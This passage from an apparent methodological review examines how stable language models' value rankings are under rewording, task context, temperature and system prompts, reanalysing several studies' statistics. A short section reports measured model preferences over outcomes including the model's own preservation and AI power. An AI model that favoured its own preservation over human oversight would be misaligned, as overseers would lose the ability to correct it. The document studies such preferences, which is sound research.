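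*Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of brand scores, is weaker evidence than it first appears. It covers 12,933 responses from three models about 20 Central and Eastern European companies, in eight languages. A classifier scored each response from −1 to 1 for how favourable it was to the company. Żatuchin sent three of the 15 prompts, a request to describe the company in detail and two paraphrases of it, five times for each combination of company, language and model. The variances used for planning came from these repeated responses.

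The projection started from a design with one language, one model, five paraphrases and five repeats, and compared ways to extend it. Adding five repeats would lower the error variance for ranking companies from 0.0062 to 0.0059, adding five paraphrases would lower it to 0.0049, and adding three languages would lower it to 0.0015. Żatuchin concluded that researchers should not add repeats beyond the fifth.

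The figure for paraphrases is uncertain because it rests on three versions of one request. Żatuchin also notes that the analysis can't cleanly separate the company-by-prompt interaction, which was estimated at zero, from higher-order interactions. The study gave no confidence intervals, and 91.9% of the scores were exactly neutral, which left very little difference between companies to measure. The allocation didn't test the planning formula, because nobody ran the competing designs to see which came closer to the truth. Under that formula, the returns from repeats shrink fastest whatever the data.

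The recommendation to add languages also depends on treating language as random. With the base design and the published variance components, the generalizability coefficient for ranking companies is 0.04 if the claim covers all languages like the eight tested. If the claim concerns only one language, the company-by-language variance becomes part of what the study is meant to measure, and the same formula gives about 0.61. Adding Estonian prompts would therefore not help a company that wants to know its reputation in Poland.

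Averaging over wordings, models or judges can't remove an error they all share. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate school lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining models made the ratings match learning less closely. Even a well-planned value study can produce a very precise ranking that reflects a habit the model shows under every wording tested, such as agreeing with whatever the question mentions.

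### What a study should report

Messing's checklist for any measurement with language models asks for the exact prompts, the model version, provider and date, the temperature, the number of repeats and the rule for extracting answers. A study of value rankings should also state:

- whether its claim covers only the wordings tested or a family of wordings, and how that family is defined
- how the wordings were written and checked, and how many were dropped and why
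- the numbers of values, wordings and repeats, with failures and refusals listed by value and wording
- the variance components for value, wording, their interaction and sampling, with intervals
- the standard error of a difference between two values, and the method used to allow for multiple comparisons
- the tiers or possible ranks, alongside the mean scores
- for any claim of invariance, the margin, when the researchers chose it, and the interval they compared with it

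## What published tests of value rankings show

Published tests of value rankings seem to contradict one another, largely because they varied different parts of the prompt, averaged different numbers of answers and compared the resulting variation with different things. Mazeika and colleagues found that rephrasing, relabelling and translating their questions hardly changed the utilities of two OpenAI models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found that noise exceeded the differences between models in 42% of cases, and that one of the same two OpenAI models was among the noisiest.

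### The case for stability

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models. The answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, related questions and answer formats, though less so on contested topics such as euthanasia. Those models are now old, and the study compared answers to individual questions rather than how the models ranked a set of values.

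Mazeika and colleagues tested the scores behind an order, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They changed the prompt in five ways:

- translating it into six other languages
- altering capitals, punctuation, spacing and spelling
- rephrasing the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"
- replacing the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2
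- placing the question after a long software-engineering task.

They fitted utilities for each version and computed the Pearson correlation between each pair of versions within the same kind of change. The correlations were high for all five kinds. They also revealed the software task in ten steps, and the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes barely changed.

Mazeika and colleagues compared these correlations with a baseline of randomly generated utilities. This shows that high correlations don't arise automatically, but not how much of the remaining disagreement comes from wording. Measuring that requires a repeat ceiling, the correlation between repeated runs with the same wording. Their closest test was a separate check, which found that utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The number of answers per prompt affected GPT-4o's utilities more than temperature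 did, which suggests that some sampling noise remained in them.

They also told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities for each. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13, so the procedure can detect a real difference in values. But those for the simulated Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. Two wordings that correlated at 0.98 would therefore match no more closely than two simulated politicians from the same wing of a party. The extreme outcomes in the list, such as global disasters, also raise these correlations.

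### Rewording compared with a change of task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) objected that such checks leave out the change that matters most in practice, the task the model is performing when it chooses, which they call the deployment context. They compared a neutral prompt with four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog (video diary) script. One line at the top of the prompt named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

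In the experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues re-examined an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who had concluded that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. The experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were objective (democracy and life expectancy). Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries on every trait in every context, 20 times in each option order. The experiment uses the same method as tests of value rankings and includes a test of rewording, though a preference among countries isn't a value in the usual sense.

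That test used only Llama-3.3-70B. Trhlik and colleagues reran the experiment with reworded task lines and again at five lower temperatures. The table shows the rewording, the change from temperature 1 to 0.8, and the change of context.

| Change (Llama-3.3-70B) | Mean rho | Mean change in rank | Decision tests significant | Country-trait combinations with a significant shift in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
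| Temperature 0.8 instead of 1 | 0.993 | 0.21 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| Reworded task lines | 0.985 | 0.36 | 3 of 30 | 31 of 90 |
| Different context | 0.924 | 1.03 | 22 of 60 | 68 of 90 |

The temperature row is close to the highest rho we could expect from repeating the same test, because it compares new answers to identical prompts. Rho is 0.007 below 1 in that row, due to sampling noise and the small change in temperature, and 0.015 below 1 when the prompts are reworded. So about half of the apparent effect of rewording is noise.

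The mean rho of 0.985 for rewording covers all six traits. The 0.924 for changing the context probably covers only the four subjective traits, because it appears beside a figure for those traits. The published rewording correlations for those four average 0.980, so changing the context still lowers the correlation almost four times as much as rewording does.

The last column of the table shows that rewording had an effect. For each repeat, Trhlik and colleagues ranked the countries by wins minus losses. They then tested whether a country's 20 ranks tended to be higher under one condition than under the other, with a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results. Rewording significantly shifted the ranks in 31 of the 90 combinations of country and trait, while no change of temperature did so in more than two. These results show a systematic wording effect, although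 it is small relative to the effect of context, and Trhlik and colleagues describe paraphrasing as incidental noise by comparison.

The gap between 31 and 68 overstates the difference between rewording and context, because each combination had five chances to shift under rewording and ten under context. Individually, 8.9% of the rewording tests and 35.6% of the context tests were significant.

### How the decision test works

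In the decision tests in the table, however, 3 of 30 results were significant. That is 10%, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce. If the tests were independent, chance would give three or more significant results about 19% of the time. The temperature runs gave 8 significant results out of 150, almost exactly the chance rate. These counts come from the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines evidence from several groups.

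For one trait and two contexts, the test builds a small table for each pair of countries:

| | First country wins | Second country wins |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | $a_k$ | $b_k$ |
| Context 2 | $c_k$ | $d_k$ |

If context makes no difference, the expected value of $a_k$ follows from the totals of its row and column:

$$E_k = \frac{(a_k+b_k)(a_k+c_k)}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of decisions in the table. The test adds up the deviations from this expectation over all 105 pairs and then squares the sum:

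$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_k (a_k - E_k)\right]^2}{\sum_k V_k}$$

$V_k$ is the variance that $a_k$ would have by chance. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose Australia beats Brazil 12 times out of 20 in a news article and 6 times out of 20 in a vlog. The expected count is 9, so the deviation is +3. This pair alone gives 3.5, just short of significance, but similar deviations in other pairs would raise the result.

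Treating each pair separately keeps a country's general popularity from being mistaken for an effect of context. Trhlik and colleagues also excluded repeats in which the model chose a different country when the order of the options was swapped, and they call the test deliberately conservative.

The test can also miss real changes because it adds the deviations before squaring them. It detects a shift only if most pairs move in the same direction, and the direction depends on which country comes first. Entering Brazil first in the example would turn +3 into −3. If the pairs are in alphabetical order, as in the study's list of countries, Indonesia is eighth of 15, so it comes first in seven of its pairs and second in the other seven. If a new context made Indonesia equally more popular against every opponent, the deviations would cancel, and the test would detect no change even if Indonesia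 rose from last place to first.

This could explain why the decision test showed little effect of rewording even though the ranks shifted in 31 combinations. It also means the 22 significant results for context may be an undercount.

The number of significant results also depends on how noisy the answers are. Context produced 22 significant results out of 60 when Llama-3.3-70B reasoned before choosing, and 41 when it chose without reasoning. Without reasoning, its choices were more consistent, with 87.7% surviving a swap of the options instead of 81.6%, so smaller shifts reached significance. Yet one of the main effects of context was smaller. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias towards the Global North by the difference in average rank between southern and northern countries. On subjective traits, that difference was two places larger under the neutral prompt than under the vlog prompt with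 reasoning, but only one place larger without it. The number of significant results also changed with the wording, rising from 22 to 31 when the alternative wording was used with reasoning.

### What one alternative wording can show

The rewording test used one alternative for each line of the instructions around the question. In the Reddit context, for example, the opening "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post", and the task line changed similarly. The question about the countries stayed the same, so the test didn't check whether the model would answer the same way if "better vibes" became "a nicer atmosphere". The result therefore applies only to rewording the instructions, in one model, and can't establish that the preferences themselves are stable when the question is reworded.

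A single alternative also says little about other rewordings of the same lines. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ wordings at random from a perturbation family and finds that none of them reverses the order of two values. With 95% confidence, the share of all wordings in the family that would reverse it is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 95% for one wording, 45% for five and 26% for ten, and it takes 59 wordings to bring it below 5%. The figures hold however wording effects are distributed, provided the study has enough repeats to remove sampling noise. Studies of five prompt variants can therefore detect a large wording effect, but they can't show that reversals are rare.

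Ten pairs of paraphrases can be even less informative about a ranking if each pair belongs to a different question. Together the pairs give an estimate of the average effect of rewording across questions, but each question has only two wordings. If honesty ranks lower under one, the study can't show which wording is unusual.

### Utilities that correlate while outcomes change places

The second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues comes closer to measuring a value ranking. It used 50 outcomes in six domains: money, human life, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own preservation, and world events. In every context, each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each option order. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted Thurstone utilities for each context, with "no change" set to zero.

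The rankings from different contexts had an average rho of 0.96, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. These figures are compatible because, with 50 outcomes, a rho of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about four places. Each outcome also had ten chances to change significantly, one for each pair of contexts, and only 21.9% of the individual comparisons showed a significant change.

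Within domains, the order of outcomes was least stable for human life, where correlations between contexts averaged 0.88 and the least similar pair of contexts averaged 0.71 across models. This domain contains 14 outcomes, a death averted or a year of healthy life added in each of seven regions, and many of them are presumably close in utility. World events, which include nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, averaged 0.96. Part of this difference may come from sampling noise, which reorders close outcomes more easily. Part of it also appears to be real, because 24% of the comparisons for human life were statistically significant, compared with 7% for world events.

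The evidence is weaker for self-preservation, the other domain where Trhlik and colleagues say the instability is concentrated. The domain has only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. Most of the instability comes from Mistral Small 4, whose average correlation in this domain was 0.76.

Some of the changes in order would matter to a safety researcher. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts. A test that used only one context could therefore reach a different conclusion about which of the two Claude ranks higher, depending on the context chosen.

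The median factor of 2.47 that Hung cites for shifts in exchange rates comes from this experiment. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The average factor between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55, because the 2.47 compares only the extremes. Both figures include some sampling noise, since the ratios would vary even across five batches of answers to the same prompt. Noise alone would produce a factor of 2.47 only if each ratio were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which seems unlikely for most pairs because each utility rests on nearly a thousand choices. Errors that large are more plausible for outcomes close to "no change", where dividing by a utility near zero magnifies small errors.

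This ratio also differs from the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked about several quantities of each good and fitted a curve to find how many units of one are worth a given number of another. Trhlik and colleagues asked about only one number of lives per region. If utility rises less than proportionally with the number of lives, the ratio of two regions' utilities doesn't equal the number of lives in one region that the model values as much as one life in the other.

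The utility experiment did not test the effects of rewording or temperature. The claim that context matters far more than paraphrasing therefore comes from one model's preferences among countries, and extending it to utilities is an inference. Changing the context is also more than a surface change, so these results limit general claims about a model's values, but not claims that those values stay the same under surface changes.

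### The case against stability

The strongest doubts come from studies that give models survey questions written for people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models on measures of cultural alignment and found that results changed with the way the questions were presented, that agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others, and that prompts didn't reliably steer a model towards a chosen culture. Only the first of these findings concerns stability under rewording. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Khan and colleagues treated instability as a single phenomenon, so their results don't show how much came from sampling and how much from presentation.

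The later study was designed to separate wording effects from sampling noise. It asked 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Earlier work had placed GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and the new study found the same general tendency. All ten models that it could place fell in the self-expression half of the map.

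The survey questions stayed the same while the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, varied. The 30 versions combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen". Each model answered every question once under each prompt, and ten more times under the first standard prompt so that the researchers could measure sampling noise.

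These prompts differ in meaning as well as wording. A model could sensibly rate religion as more important when answering for an average human being than when answering for an unspecified individual. All 30 prompts also tell the model that it is a person, so the answers describe the values of a simulated respondent rather than those of an AI assistant.

For each model $m$ and question $q$, the study calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

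$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the ten repeats, and the second is the standard deviation of the answers across the 30 prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and its median was 0.87.

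### Testing the noise-to-signal ratio

When GPT-4o-mini was asked whether it had ever signed a petition, the standard deviation was 0.52 across repeats, 0.45 across prompts and 0.54 between models. The ratio is (0.52 + 0.45)/0.54, or about 1.8, because the formula adds the first two deviations. Using either one alone would give a ratio below 1.

Independent sources of noise add as variances, not as standard deviations, so the combined noise is $\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.45^2} = 0.69$ and the ratio is 1.27. Recalculating every case from the published table this way leaves about 37 of the 117 above 1, or 32% instead of 42%. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* defends the simple sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise. A ratio below 1 calculated from that bound would show that a measurement is reliable enough, but a ratio above 1 doesn't show that it is unreliable.

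For the two GPT models, the formula may also count sampling noise twice. According to the study's description of its methods, these models ran at their default temperature in every stage, although the prompt term is defined at temperature 0. If the default applied, the answers to the 30 prompts already vary because of both sampling and wording, so adding the repeat term counts the sampling again. Without that term, the petition ratio would be 0.45/0.54, or 0.83. The spread across 30 prompts would then be smaller than the spread across ten repeats of one prompt, so there would be no sign of a wording effect. GPT-4o would have about one question with a ratio above 1 instead of six, and GPT-4o-mini none instead of two.

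The nine open models don't have this problem, because they answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0 and the repeats at temperature 1. But the sum mixes results from two temperatures, so it doesn't describe the models at either one.

The ratio makes comparisons between models look less reliable than they are, for two further reasons. First, its prompt term includes shifts that all models share. For example, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models, on average, towards self-expressive and secular values. Shared shifts cancel when models are compared, because every model received the same 30 prompts. Second, the ratio describes a single answer, while each position on the map averages over ten prompts. If the prompts were independent, this averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of about three.

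In other respects the study understates the noise. It measured repeats under only one prompt, and another prompt might give less consistent answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a repeat term of zero for every question because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the researchers ran the repeats deterministically. They acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the noise. Sending the same prompt ten times at temperature 1 would have been enough to measure it without a seed setting.

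The denominator also depends on which models are in the study. If all 12 gave almost the same answer to a question, every ratio for that question would be high, no matter how stable each model was. The ratio therefore measures whether a question distinguishes between models. This is close to rank-order stability, which Kovač and colleagues distinguished from the order of values within one model.

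The evidence on tone is stronger because it compares averages over ten prompts. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, more than the 1.69 units between it and GPT-4o under the standard tone. Qwen2.5-3B never moved more than 0.11 units. Mistral and Qwen both answered at temperature 0, so ordinary sampling noise can't explain these results. However, Mistral gave usable answers to the questions on God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so its averages for different tones may cover different descriptions of the respondent, which could explain some of its movement.

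The study also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of 29 prompts. Each change is measured against its answer to the first standard prompt, which cannot have been its most common answer. If it had been, no answer could have appeared more than five times in 30, so there would have been at least six different answers, with a standard deviation of at least 1.7. The reported standard deviation is 1.23, so most of the other prompts must have agreed with one another more than the count of 25 suggests.

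### A reworded question and missing answers

An unplanned comparison in the same study shows that rewording a survey question can change how reliable it is. The original question on religion is "How important is God in your life?" AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic, often refused to answer it, so the researchers first used a version about "the role of God". With that version, religion was the least reliable of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and abortion became the least reliable question.

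*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* concludes that the paraphrase hid AceGPT's refusals and turned them into unstable answers. That may explain the maximum, but a change in one model's noise can't move a median across 12 models very far. AceGPT could affect the other models' ratios through the denominator, which includes its average answer, or the new wording could have changed several models' answers. Either way, one paraphrase changed which question looked least reliable, so a researcher who rewords a question to avoid refusals needs to test the new version like any other.

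Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the study's 30 prompts, and AceGPT gave none about national pride. The researchers sensibly left the standard deviation undefined in these three cases, because a value of zero would have made a model that never answers look perfectly stable. That leaves 117 of the 120 cases.

The results include partial refusals. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56 for AceGPT on abortion, is based on 9 usable answers from 30 prompts and 5 from 10 repeats. On happiness, AceGPT answered only 6 of the 30 prompts and gave the same answer each time, so its prompt term was zero. Refusal also varied with temperature. AceGPT never answered the question on national pride at temperature 0, but gave 5 usable answers in 10 repeats at temperature 1. A study run only at temperature 0 would have recorded this as a consistent refusal.

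### Why the studies disagree

| Test | What changed | Repeats | Main result | Sampling noise separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, utilities, two models | Language, typing, phrasing, labels, unrelated text | Usually 10 per prompt | High correlations | No, apart from a temperature check |
| Trhlik and colleagues, countries, one model | One rewording of the task lines | 20 in each order | Mean rho 0.985 | Yes, with temperature runs as an approximate ceiling |
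| Trhlik and colleagues, utilities, five models | Five task contexts | 10 in each order | Mean rho 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes shift somewhere | In the significance tests, but not in rho or the exchange rates |
| *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, survey answers, 12 models | 30 system prompts | 10 for one prompt, otherwise none | Noise above signal in 49 of 117 cases | Partly, with possible double counting for two models |

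Differences between the models tested can't explain the whole disagreement, because GPT-4o produced both kinds of result. Its utilities correlated highly across the rewordings used by Mazeika and colleagues, yet the model exceeded the noise threshold on six of the ten survey questions. The studies differ in how much they averaged, since a fitted utility combines many choices while the noise-to-signal ratio describes one answer. The country experiment shows that single answers can be unreliable even when a ranking built from thousands of them is stable. Llama-3.3-70B chose a different country in about 18% of repeats when the options changed places, but its rankings at temperatures 0.8 and 1 had an average rho of 0.993.

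Pairwise studies will also tend to find smaller effects from rewording than rating studies, even with the same model and rewordings, because a prompt can't favour every option at once in a forced choice.

The prompt changes also range from new punctuation to a new task. Effects were small in the tests that stayed closest to the prompt's original meaning, including the clinical-decisions study. They were larger when the prompt changed the respondent's tone, identity or task. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also used different models and measures. The comparison within Llama-3.3-70B is better evidence, because it kept the model, questions and measures the same.

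The choice of measure can reverse conclusions about which model is more stable. Trhlik and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least, judging by the number of significant results, and they suggest that sensitivity grows with capability. In the utility experiment, 33% of the comparisons were significant for Claude and 12% for Llama. But the average change in rank was almost the same, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Noisier answers from Llama would explain this, since noise changes ranks by chance and makes real changes harder to detect. Noisy judges looked robust in *JudgeSense* for a similar reason. The survey study's results are consistent with this, with a median ratio of 1.34 for Llama and 0.46 for Claude, although Claude's figure leaves out sampling noise. Claude did shift more on exchange rates, by a median factor of 3.68 compared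 with 1.69 for Llama, so the data don't support a single ordering of the two models by stability.
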